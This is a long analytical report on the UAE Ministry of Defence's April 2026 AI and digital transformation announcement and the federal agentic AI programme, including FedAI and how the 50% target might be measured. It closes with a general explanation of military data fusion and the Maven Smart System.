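# The UAE Ministry of Defence's 2026 artificial intelligence and digital transformation projects

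## What the ministry announced in April 2026

In late April 2026, the Ministry of Defence of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it was preparing a package of digital transformation and artificial intelligence (AI) projects. The press reported this on 26 April. Three days earlier, the federal government had set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI takes actions as well as answering questions. Military conflict in the region had been escalating since at least early March.

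The fullest account of the package is a seven-sentence report in Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper. Other outlets printed shorter or reworded versions of the same material. A few searches in English and Arabic found no original text from the ministry or from WAM, the state news agency. One may well exist, because the press reports share so many phrases that they probably come from a single statement. Agreement among them is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, and where their wording differs, it is hard to tell whether the ministry or an editor chose it.

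### The terms

Digital transformation means replacing paper, separate databases and manual procedures with connected digital systems. It does not have to involve AI. A small example is a base moving its spare-parts ledger into a database that storekeepers at every other base can search.

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and suggests options, leaving the decision to a person. For example, it might compare a truck fleet's maintenance records with the schedule of upcoming exercises and suggest which trucks to service first. A transport officer would then accept or overrule the suggestion.

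Agentic AI carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An AI agent is a system of this kind with a particular job. For example, an agent that keeps a depot stocked with tyres could check the shelves, ask suppliers for quotations, fill in the purchase order and chase the delivery, and the quartermaster might see only the result. This example is hypothetical. The reports of the April announcement contain no examples, which is part of the reason they are hard to interpret.

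### The stated aims

Gulf News reported that the programme would use AI "to support planning and data analysis". The word "support" suggests decision-support systems rather than software that acts by itself, but one verb is weak evidence. "Planning" is also vague, because in a defence ministry it can mean setting next year's budget, deciding how many pilots to train over the next decade, or working out how to move a brigade in wartime. Errors in these tasks have very different consequences.

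The wording also varies on this point. SceneNow's *AI & Digital Projects Planned to Modernise UAE Defence Systems* describes AI as supporting "planning, data analysis and decision-making". If the ministry used the term "decision-making", it was publicly placing AI closer to command than the Gulf News version implies. The shorter Gulf News list seems the safer reading for now. It also appears in The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE defence ministry taps AI to sharpen military planning and operations* and in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Defense Capabilities Through AI Innovation*, although either outlet may have followed Gulf News.

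The announced projects also include "advanced systems for more efficient resource management". The reports do not list the resources, which in a defence ministry would ordinarily include money, people, fuel, vehicles and spare parts. Gulf News placed these systems "alongside" the AI work, so some of them may be ordinary databases and accounting software. SceneNow wrote that they are also for "operational coordination", which could mean anything from scheduling transport to directing units in the field.

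The ministry hopes for a faster response to security and technological challenges at home and abroad. The reports don't link this aim to any particular system. Of the ministry's aims, this one also changed the most in retelling. CoinGeek's *UAE to use AI in defense*, which credits Gulf News, kept the technological challenges but omitted the security ones.

The remaining items are better digital infrastructure, the integration of AI across defence operations, and national skills. Gulf News wrote that the projects "form part of a wider strategy" with these goals, while The Global Filipino Magazine wrote that the initiative itself "extends to" infrastructure and skills. If Gulf News is right, the integration of AI across defence operations, the broadest goal in the announcement, belongs to a wider strategy that the newspaper did not name, and the April package might deliver only part of it.

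"Operations" can also mean two things. Gulf News wrote of aligning the defence sector's operations with the goal of a more responsive digital government, which suggests office work such as processing requests, issuing approvals and keeping records. It also wrote of modernising "operational systems" and strengthening readiness, which sounds military. The ministry probably meant both, but the text does not establish that "AI across defence operations" includes combat or is limited to administration.

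The ministry plans to "build national capabilities" to lead later transformation work. The Global Filipino Magazine explained this as the ability to sustain and lead future efforts, beyond carrying out the current projects. "National" most likely refers to Emirati citizens. If so, the aim is partly to rely less on outside specialists, though the reports do not say this and the announced projects themselves depend on outside partners. Gulf News reported that the ministry also wants the armed forces to rank among the leading institutions in adopting advanced technology.

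### What is missing

The reports give no budget, project list, start or finish dates, or measures of success. They mention "strategic partners" without naming any. The Gulf News report does not mention agentic AI or the federal 50% target. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentioned the target in a closing paragraph on earlier UAE announcements, but the outlet made that connection itself.

Some of this secrecy is normal for a defence ministry, since an adversary who knows the supplier can work out which software to study. The need for secrecy is a weaker explanation for the missing timetable. The federal plan of 23 April, by comparison, had a two-year deadline and a named official to oversee it. The ministry may also have published details that the newspapers left out.

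The missing project list is the most serious gap. The seven sentences in Gulf News could describe a package limited to payroll and warehouse software or one that included software for planning air strikes. The missing dates make it hard to judge progress, because there is no deadline for the projects the ministry is "preparing to roll out". The lack of any mention of agentic AI is weak evidence either way, since a short news report could easily omit it and the broad phrase about integrating AI systems could include it.

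### The strategy the ministry cited

The ministry placed the projects under the UAE Digital Transformation Strategy 2031. Gulf News described the strategy's aim as "a more agile and responsive digital government", and The Global Filipino Magazine called it a national agenda for a leaner, more responsive government. Both descriptions concern the speed and efficiency of government in general, and neither includes a defence target. The strategy is easy to confuse with the UAE's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031, a separate document that CoinGeek dates to 2017.

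The UAE's President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, wrote in the opening message of the government's digital transformation report, *تقرير التحول الرقمي الحكومي 2024* (2024), that technology should be a bridge to progress, security and stability for all.

The reference to the digital government strategy is some evidence, though not strong, that a good part of the package is administrative. A ministry buying only battlefield software would have little reason to cite that strategy, but this ministry was already presenting itself as part of federal reform. Al Bowardi, a former minister of state for defence, wrote in *Minister of State for Defense*, a statement on the ministry's website, that the ministry sought to support federal efforts to improve government performance. He also listed AI among the fields in which the UAE wanted to be a pioneer.

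The ministry also cited "the directives of the country's leadership" as its authority, but the reports do not identify a leader or a particular order. Official announcements in the UAE often use such phrases, so the wording does not show that the package resulted from the federal decision of 23 April, even though the dates are close.

### Who runs defence

| Post | Holder in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supreme Commander of the Armed Forces | Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, President of the UAE |
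| Minister of Defence | Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, also Deputy Prime Minister and Crown Prince of Dubai |
| Minister of State for Defence Affairs | Mohamed bin Mubarak Fadhel Al Mazrouei |
| Chief of Staff of the Armed Forces | Lieutenant General Issa Saif bin Ablan Al Mazrouei |
| Undersecretary of the Ministry of Defence | Lieutenant General Ibrahim Nasser Al Alawi |

The President is the Supreme Commander. AFP's *Dubai crown prince named UAE defence minister* (2024) reports that Sheikh Hamdan became minister on 14 July 2024, when his father, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the appointment on X. The President had approved the appointment, as Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed visits the UAE Ministry of Defence* recorded soon afterwards.

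The Minister of State for Defence Affairs is a second, more junior defence minister. Al Mazrouei came to the post from civil administration. The UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Mohamed bin Mubarak Fadhel Al Mazrouei* lists 13 years as undersecretary of the Abu Dhabi Crown Prince's Court and a business degree with a major in finance. The Chief of Staff is the most senior officer in the armed forces, and the ministry's undersecretary is its most senior official below the ministers. Both are lieutenant generals.

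Sheikh Hamdan also chairs the Defence Council, which brings together senior figures from the ministry and the armed forces. It met at least three times in 2026. *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs first Defence Council meeting of 2026* (Dubai Media Office, 2026) lists those present at the first meeting, early in the year, as the Minister of State, the Chief of Staff, the undersecretary and senior officers. They reviewed modernisation and "the adoption of new technologies", along with plans for readiness and efficiency. The account describes reviews and discussions but no decisions, so it is unclear whether the Council approves projects such as the April package or only hears about them.

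### The overseeing office

Gulf News reported that the Office of the Assistant Minister of State for Digital Transformation, Technology and Artificial Intelligence would oversee the package. The Global Filipino Magazine described a more active role, writing that the office "will coordinate implementation" alongside the partners. The difference would matter if a system failed, because an office that coordinates implementation runs the work from day to day, while one that only supervises may do no more than read progress reports.

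A few searches found the office only in press reports about the package, none of which identifies who holds the post, when the government created it or whom the holder reports to. The title suggests a deputy to a minister of state. Since the ministry has a Minister of State for Defence Affairs, the simplest guess is that the office is part of the ministry and reports to Al Mazrouei.

The overseeing office could in principle also belong to an assistant to Omar Sultan Al Olama, the federal Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy, and Remote Work Applications. Al Olama himself does not fit, because he is a minister of state and the office belongs to an assistant minister of state with a different list of duties. The National Defence College (2026) used his full title when he lectured there on 11 February. He has also had contact with the ministry, and was among the officials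 who welcomed Sheikh Hamdan on his first visit as minister in 2024. If one of his assistants does hold the office, a civilian department would be supervising defence projects instead of the ministry supervising its own.

### The security background

The President visited the ministry on 8 March 2026, seven weeks before the announcement. Officials briefed him on the readiness of the armed forces "amid the ongoing military escalation", according to *UAE President visits Ministry of Defence* (2026) on his official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. Those with him included Sheikh Hamdan, Al Mazrouei, Al Alawi and Faisal Al Bannai, the President's adviser on strategic research and advanced technology.

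On 6 May the ministry's spokesman, Brigadier Staff Dr Theyab Ghanim Almazrouei, was more specific about the threat. In an interview with WAM, published by Aletihad as *Armed Forces safeguard nation's sovereignty* (2026), he credited the armed forces with early detection, accurate analysis and rapid decision-making against aerial threats, including ballistic missiles and drones. He did not give dates or numbers, or name the attacker. He said the military branches and security bodies responded jointly, within a national crisis-management system, to protect lives and property and keep normal life going.

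The ministry's interest in AI is older than the escalation. Al Bowardi's statement predates July 2024, and Al Mazrouei already held his post by then. Detecting a missile and deciding how to meet it within minutes requires fast data analysis, so the escalation may have affected the timing of the April announcement or its emphasis on swift response. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opened its report with "months of geopolitical tensions", but the reports do not quote the ministry giving the escalation as the reason for the package.

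### What the ministry has published since

No progress report on the package has surfaced since April. The ministry and its officials have published more general material, of which the spokesman's interview of 6 May is the most informative. Ten days after the press reported the package, Almazrouei spoke of "developing capabilities in artificial intelligence, unmanned systems and cyber warfare" and of training Emirati personnel in advanced technologies. He did not mention the package. His remarks establish that the ministry wants AI for warfare as well as for administration, but he did not say whether it is pursuing the military uses through the April projects or through separate programmes.

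The Defence Council held its second meeting of the year on 9 June. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs second Defence Council Meeting of 2026* (2026), it discussed development and modernisation plans, readiness, "human and technical capabilities", and future projects supporting the ministry's priorities. The account does not mention AI, the package or the overseeing office. It names the Chief of Staff and the undersecretary among those present, but not Al Mazrouei. Emarat Al Youm's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026), an Arabic report of the same meeting, led with Sheikh Hamdan's remark that the country was continuing to invest in its defence capabilities under the President's directives.

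The package could well have been among the "future projects", but the phrase is too vague to count as evidence. Emarat Al Youm's *حمدان بن محمد يترأّس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس الدفاع للعام 2026* (2026) again reported a discussion of future projects and initiatives in support of the ministry's priorities, this time at the third meeting, on 5 October. Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد يترأّس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس الدفاع للعام 2026* (2026) used almost the same Arabic words as Emarat Al Youm had in June to report that Sheikh Hamdan reviewed updates on files and programmes for developing the defence system. This standard phrasing doesn't show whether the projects were on schedule or had not begun.

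On 27 August the ministry launched Biladi ("my country"), a programme to train Emiratis in leadership and specialist skills. Emarat Al Youm's *وزارة الدفاع تطلق برنامج "بلادي" لتطوير الكفاءات الوطنية وبناء القدرات القيادية والتخصصية* (2026) described it as a long-term investment in people. Its purpose resembles the April goal of building national capabilities, but that is the only link, and a defence ministry has many reasons to train people that are unrelated to AI.

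The ministry had another opportunity to speak publicly in November, at the federal government's annual meetings. A spokesman, Brigadier Staff Abdulnasser Al Humaidi, spoke there in a session on readiness and strategic deterrence. Aletihad's *خلال الاجتماعات السنوية للحكومة.. جلسة «درع الوطن* (2026) reported on 9 November that he called the armed forces the nation's shield and attributed their readiness to the continuous development of their capabilities.

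The military press has not supplied the missing information either. *UAE 2026* (2026), a survey of the country's AI achievements that year in the military magazine Al Jundi, covers the federal plan for agentic AI, driverless taxis in Dubai and drones that monitor houbara birds, but not the Ministry of Defence's package.

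## How the federal agentic AI programme works and whether it covers defence

The federal agentic AI programme has an April 2028 deadline, named people in charge, a list of technology companies and a series of reported meetings, all of which the Ministry of Defence's announcement lacked. No published text establishes that the ministry's package belongs to the programme. If it does, the same deadline and supervisors probably apply to it, but the two may be separate efforts that became public in the same week.

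### The order of 23 April

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the Prime Minister, announced the two-year target at a Cabinet meeting and attributed it to the President's directives. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government plans to redesign its policies, processes and procedures around what AI can do, and expects this to lower running costs and speed up services.

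Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister who chairs the Presidential Court, oversees the programme. Under him, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs a taskforce that closely monitors its implementation. Later accounts say Al Gergawi chairs an executive committee or a national committee, probably the same body under other names.

Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, their speed, their understanding of the technology and their command of AI tools. The criteria do not include error rates, complaints or money saved. They therefore give ministers more reason to adopt AI quickly and widely than to hold back a system that isn't ready. Under the order, however, ministries will introduce the technology in phases, with continuous assessment of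 performance and impact before wider use.

The same Cabinet meeting approved some rules that agents would need. An agent that processes a business permit, for example, might have to read records held by three or four government bodies. One new policy makes digital records the official source of core data on government services, and another lets bodies collect data once and share it securely. A new guide for digital projects emphasises feasibility studies and pilots. The summary of these rules does not mention military data.

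The government announced the 50% target before it had worked out how to meet it. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), an account on a Dubai government website, describes a briefing that Al Gergawi gave the Prime Minister on 12 May, nearly three weeks after the announcement. His team was still identifying what a 50% shift would require. The survey of government work might have shown whether 50% was a sensible figure, but it is mentioned only in accounts of later months.

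The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which reviews the programme, existed before it under another name. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* reports that the Prime Minister renamed the council, with Sheikh Mansour in the chair. Aletihad's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development meeting* (2026) records that it was reviewing the ministries' readiness by 13 May. The council still handles other business, and its later agendas included visas, food safety and strategic reserves of essential goods.

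### A team in each ministry

The order reached individual ministries on 18 May, when the Cabinet approved a framework of roles for every ministry and federal entity. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each entity forms a team under its own minister or head, made up of its leaders for services, operations, digital transformation and AI. The team carries out the conversion, sets its targets and chooses the indicators used to evaluate it.

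Letting each ministry choose its indicators is reasonable up to a point, since a tax authority and a weather service do very different work. But the team that needs a good result also helps decide what counts as one, and its leader is a minister whose own assessment depends on speed. A common counting rule would limit this problem, but none appears in the account.

The Cabinet also approved the first list of services to convert, in four categories: services for citizens, for residents and for businesses, and general public services. The published summary gives the categories but not the individual services.

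At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, which Sheikh Mohammed called the largest in the government's history. It divides them into leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. An online platform will adjust the lessons to each person's job and skill level. Zawya, a business news site, reported that the government also announced a knowledge partnership with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

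### The first four agents

Two days later the government held a retreat for more than 400 ministers, federal leaders and media officials and launched four AI agents. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes each agent in a sentence or so, mostly about benefits. The middle column below condenses those descriptions. The government did not publish the agents' inputs and outputs, so those in the right-hand column are inferred from the job each agent does.

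| Agent | The government's description | Probable inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing | Takes purchase requests, supplier offers and buying rules; produces a comparison of offers or a draft order |
| Tax auditing | Improves data verification and tax reviews | Takes tax returns and business records; produces a list of discrepancies for an auditor |
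| Customer happiness (customer service) | Gives service staff rapid access to information | Takes a customer's question and the rules of the service; produces an answer for the employee to use |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems | Takes fault reports and system logs; produces a diagnosis, a suggested repair or possibly the repair itself |

These descriptions are more modest than the language used in April. The procurement agent "supports" a team, the customer service agent helps an employee answer, and the technical agent assists technicians. The technical agent also "manages" IT services, so it may do some things alone. Such software could be close to a decision-support system. The agents may well do more than the descriptions suggest, but the account gives no case numbers, error rates or list of ministries using them.

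ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, was further along. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who is also Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology, told the retreat that ADNOC had more than 115 AI agents working in functions such as personnel, finance, procurement and auditing. He said the company had trained 20,000 employees to build agentic models for their own jobs, that 3,000 such models were active, and that use of agentic AI had reached 80% over the previous 90 days.

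These are ADNOC's own figures, and the last one could mean that 80% of all staff used an agent at least once in three months, that 80% of trained staff did, or something else. The 3,000 models come to about one for every seven people trained, which is plausible if many people try the tool and fewer keep using it. ADNOC is a company with commercial records and a large technology budget, so its experience is only a rough guide to a ministry. But it is a large Emirati organisation that already reports using agents for the back-office jobs in the federal programme.

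### From survey to launch

In June, Sheikh Mohammed approved the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, a new regulator and coordinator that reports directly to the Cabinet. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it takes over the functions of the federal AI office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator, and the UAE Data Office. Al Olama, the Minister of State for AI, chairs the Authority. It sets standards for data, AI and digital transformation and ensures that federal entities comply. It also manages government data and promotes data sharing among those entities. The account does not list defence as part of the mandate or as an exception to it.

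Practical work in the ministries began at about the same time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* describes a workshop in Dubai for more than 300 officials. According to Middle East AI News, a newsletter that uses AI in its writing, the resulting work began in June. Each of the 50 entities had 90 days to explore its options, design a system, plan its rollout and launch at least one AI-enabled service or operation, while a central team monitored progress.

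The work has two tracks, one for public services and one for the government's internal operations. More than 140 officials examined ten areas of internal work, including human resources, procurement, finance, legislative affairs, internal audit and facilities management. They assessed each candidate by its number of transactions, its effect on the people it serves, the maturity of the process and the readiness of the data. A ministry might therefore choose checking supplier invoices over handling a rare and complicated licence, because invoices arrive every day, follow fixed rules and are already in a database.

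Later that month Al Gergawi addressed 600 employees of the Presidential Court and his own ministry at another workshop, Emarat Al Youm reported. On 1 July the Ministerial Council reviewed the programme's timetable, stages and tracks, and discussed proposed projects in business, corporate governance, cybersecurity and other government sectors, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). The article does not include the timetable.

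In August the programme expanded beyond services and office work. More than 100 officials attended the launch of a track for strategy, foresight, policymaking, government performance and related work. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, by the Indian news agency ANI (2026), described the track as having seven pillars. The organisers presented a framework for classifying tasks and the principle that humans lead while AI enables. Helping to write policy is much less routine than checking invoices, and it is harder to tell when an agent has done it badly.

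Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that the first phase had ended by 9 September. That phase covered building skills, surveying and assessing government services, operations and tasks, and setting priorities. Ministries had submitted projects for launch "in the coming phase". If the 90-day period began in June, it ended at about this time, but the article does not include how many of the 50 entities had launched anything. Some may have done so without publicity. The council also reviewed plans for a laboratory to apply agentic AI to customer service and for competitions in which employees develop solutions.

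The council met again in mid-October and discussed the results of connecting ministries and federal entities to FedAI, the shared technical platform. The connection work had therefore begun at least six weeks before the Cabinet formally approved the platform. Emarat Al Youm reported that the council also reviewed agentic projects still under development in various fields of government.

### The November strategy and FedAI

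On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI and the launch of FedAI. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the main targets. The government wants to train 80,000 employees and cut the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies by at least half. It also wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90% and to run at least 90% of its agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure.

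The time target is easy to check if ministries recorded how long the work took before. The accuracy target is ambiguous because the published version includes no starting level or method of measurement. If an office gets 80 of every 100 decisions right, a 90% improvement could mean 90% fewer mistakes, which would leave two wrong decisions instead of 20, or it could loosely mean 90% accuracy, which would leave ten. It cannot mean 90% more correct decisions, because that would be 152 out of 100.

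FedAI (the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem) is meant to spare each federal body from building its own system. Al Bayan describes a single portal where officials can browse approved suppliers, available products, existing uses and the requirements for connecting a system to others. Without FedAI, a ministry that wants an agent to check invoices would have to find a supplier, buy access to a model and arrange secure computers itself. With it, the ministry could see whether another ministry already had such an agent, adapt it and run it in the shared environment. The government expects FedAI to lower costs, improve purchasing and reduce its staff's unregulated use of online AI tools. The platform also offers sovereign hosting of open models, whose files an organisation can download and run itself.

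Sheikh Hamdan, the Minister of Defence, attended the announcement of FedAI's first 17 partners on 27 November. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026), published the same day, lists the companies that will help train federal employees. Seven companies are on both lists.

| Role | Companies |
|---|---|
| FedAI and training | Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services |
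| FedAI only | G42, Core42, du, Moro Hub, IBM, Cohere, SAAL, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI, EDC |
| Training only | ai71, Accenture |

Al Bayan identifies EDC only by its initials. Companies know their own products and can teach them well, but many employees may learn about agentic AI from businesses with an interest in what their ministries buy next.

The first large product for the public is Mira, an assistant for government services that will be available from March 2027, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026). *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (Gulf News, 2026) reported that the Cabinet approved Mira in the same week as FedAI. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, adds that people will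 type or speak a request without needing to know which department handles it, and that all government services will be on Mira before the end of 2027.

### What would count as 50%

The government has not publicly explained how it will measure the share of services converted. Suppose it provides 100 federal services and converts 50 rarely used ones that together account for 5% of all transactions. It has then converted 50% if it counts services, but 5% if it counts transactions. Converting only the four busiest services, on the other hand, might cover most transactions but only 4% of services.

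The list of things to convert also varies. In April, Sheikh Mohammed spoke of "sectors and services", and the same announcement elsewhere added operations. The account of 12 May lists processes and services, while the framework of 18 May refers to at least half of federal services and operations. In June, Al Gergawi spoke of operations, procedures and services, and ANI's August report lists operations, services and tasks. Some of this variation probably comes from translation or loose drafting. The choice of unit still affects the result, because a single service such as renewing a licence can contain 30 tasks, and an agent might perform 15 of them without being able to complete a renewal.

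The ministries consider the number of transactions when they decide what to convert first. At least some of them must therefore have the data to weight a count by transactions, and they should tend to choose busy services. The government may still measure success by counting services, however. The August framework for classifying tasks might contain a counting rule, but its published description is too brief to tell.

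"Converted" also needs a definition. An agent that drafts a reply for an employee changes a service much less than one that reads the application, decides it and issues the document. If the government counted both, the four agents from May could already count towards the target. If a service counted as converted once it was available through Mira, the government could pass 50% in 2027 even if officials still handled most cases in the old way.

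The September review and the November announcements give no percentage for progress so far. The published achievements are four agents, a completed survey, projects that ministries have submitted, connections to FedAI, and contracts or partnerships for training. These show that the programme is active after seven months, but not what percentage it has reached.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East called the 90-day period "a critical proving ground" and pointed to a growing view that success depends less on sophisticated models than on well-organised processes and data. The concern is fair because ministers are judged on speed, and adding an agent to a bad procedure may just produce bad results faster. The officials' selection criteria partly address this by including the maturity of a process and the readiness of its data. At the May retreat, Al Olama argued for moving quickly because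 governments that fall behind in agentic AI risk a widening gap in capability.

Faisal expects any failure by the agents to be as public as a success. That seems doubtful while the rule for counting services towards the target is unpublished. Everyone would notice a crashed website, but a ministry could convert 50 little-used services and report that it had met the target, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

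### Whether defence is included

The best evidence that the programme covers defence is the wording of the May framework, which assigns roles to each ministry and federal entity and puts the minister at the head of each team. The Ministry of Defence is a federal ministry, and the published account contains no exception for it. Read literally, the framework requires Sheikh Hamdan to lead a team that converts defence services or operations to agentic AI. Sheikh Mohammed also described the training as covering every ministry, authority and government entity.

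The internal operations track makes this reading more plausible. A defence ministry employs people, pays invoices, audits its accounts and maintains buildings, much as a ministry of education does. Agents for those jobs would not have to deal with weapons or battle plans, and their work would overlap with the better resource management the ministry promised in its announcement.

Sheikh Hamdan attended the Cabinet meetings of 23 April and 18 May, the briefing of 12 May and the FedAI announcement in November. His attendance is limited evidence that the programme covers defence, because his other posts, as a Deputy Prime Minister and Crown Prince of Dubai, would also explain it. The Foreign Minister also attended the April meeting. In his remarks on FedAI, Sheikh Hamdan spoke of government entities in general and of everyday government work, and did not mention the armed forces.

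The first services on the Cabinet's list are for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, so military work is unlikely to be converted early. The ministry could still be included, because a defence ministry can provide services to citizens, such as handling applications from recruits, and the programme also covers internal operations, which are outside the list. The published account of the 90-day scheme does not name the 50 entities in it, so it does not show whether the ministry is one of them.

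The other main reason for doubt is that the ministry's own text, as reported by Gulf News, cites the digital government strategy and not the federal programme. Timing may partly explain this. The federal programme was only three days old when the press reported the package, and the Cabinet did not create the ministry teams until more than three weeks later. Officials had probably been preparing the defence projects for some time and would have written the announcement around the strategy they already had. Timing is a weaker explanation for the months since, in which no public statement connecting the projects to the federal programme has surfaced.

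Press reports link the defence package to the federal target mainly by presenting them together. CoinGeek, for instance, covered both in one article, attributing the defence part to Gulf News and taking the federal part from the government's announcement of 23 April. No official says in either part that the package belongs to the target. The published reports contain no promise by the Ministry of Defence to run half of its operations on agentic AI, though a reader could easily conclude that it had made one.

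The ministry's office work most likely falls under the federal programme, while military operations stay outside it. The armed forces answer to the President as Supreme Commander, and the programme's published examples are all civilian or administrative. This is an inference from the wording and the examples, and a published list of participating entities could prove it wrong.

Even if the programme covers the Ministry of Defence, it would still be unclear how much the ministry has to convert. The May framework could require the government to convert half of all federal services and operations, or each ministry to convert half of its own. If there were ten ministries with 100 services each, the first reading would allow five ministries to convert everything and the Ministry of Defence to convert nothing, since the government would still reach 500 out of 1,000. Under the second, the ministry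 would have to hand 50 of its own services to agents by April 2028, and after converting payroll and spare-parts orders it might have to consider more sensitive work.

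## How AI is used in defence planning, data analysis and resource management

The Ministry of Defence has not published designs for the planning, data analysis and resource management tools that Gulf News reported in April. Comparable systems elsewhere, mostly in the United States and Britain, are therefore the best guide to how the tools might work, though the ministry's own may be quite different.

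### Data analysis

Armed forces collect far more data than their analysts can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from the satellite company Maxar. In 2022 Maxar's chief technology officer estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said people used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. His percentages are an impression rather than a measurement, but armed forces buy software such as Maven because of the imbalance he describes.

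Data fusion combines records from different sources into one picture. In a hypothetical example, a patrol, a radar and a satellite each record a small boat off the Emirati coast on the same morning.

| Source | The record as it arrives | The record in a common format |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol's written report | Grey boat, about 12 metres, beside the north buoy at 06:10 | Boat, 12 m, at the buoy's coordinates, 02:10 UTC |
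| Radar reading | A contact at a certain bearing and distance from the station | Unknown vessel, 5 nautical miles east of the buoy, 02:25 UTC |
| Satellite image | A picture of a stretch of coast | Boat, 11 to 13 m, at a harbour 10 nautical miles west of the buoy, 01:40 UTC |

A language model can extract the time, place and description from the patrol's text. An image-recognition model finds the boat in the satellite picture and estimates its length, and simple geometry converts the radar's bearing and distance into a position. The times must also be in the same time zone. The UAE is four hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so if software read the patrol's 06:10 local time as UTC, it would place the sighting almost four hours after the radar contact and probably count two boats.

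Next, the software tests whether one boat could have produced all three records. The boat would have had 30 minutes to cover the 10 nautical miles between the harbour and the buoy, then 15 minutes to cover the 5 nautical miles to the radar contact. Both legs require 20 knots, which a 12-metre boat can manage, and the estimated lengths agree, so the software joins the records into one track.

The system then ranks the track against those of other vessels at sea that morning, using rules set by officers or a model trained on past cases. A boat heading for an oil terminal with its identification signal off would rank above a dhow that returns by the same route every day. The analyst sees a symbol on a map and an entry near the top of a list, and can open the three records behind the track.

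Each of these steps can go wrong without any sign of it on the map. If the analyst looks an hour after the radar contact, the boat could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of its symbol. The match could also be false. The boat in the harbour may have been a fishing boat that stayed close to shore, in which case the track wrongly shows it taking a suspicious route. Stricter matching rules reduce false matches, but they more often show one boat as two.

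Missing sources are harder to notice. While the radar is down for repairs, the water it normally covers looks empty, and an analyst can't tell whether it really is unless the software shades the areas nobody is watching. Copied reports can make one sighting of a boat look like two independent ones, as when a second unit forwards the patrol's report in its own words.

#### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind in military use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. The US command for the Middle East ran it on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Language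 models let analysts ask questions in ordinary words and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

Maven therefore covers much more than data analysis. A ministry that says it wants AI for "data analysis" might mean only the steps up to the map, or the whole process up to the weapon.

In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the US agency for satellite intelligence, said that Maven had 20,000 active users. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense (2025), he also said that one targeting cell had cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from hours to minutes during an exercise. Palantir, the supplier, claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for over two years. CSIS extrapolates from that claim to estimate about 80,000 users in 2026.

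In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. Whitworth said the army wants to be able to make 1,000 good decisions on targets in an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

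These figures all measure speed, staffing or use, not errors. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour, but gives no accuracy figures to support this. A buyer would want to know how often Maven puts a yellow box around the wrong object, and how often the analyst notices.

NATO now has its own version of Maven, which was once only American. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*) and has security clearance for classified networks. It can run AI models from several suppliers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*.

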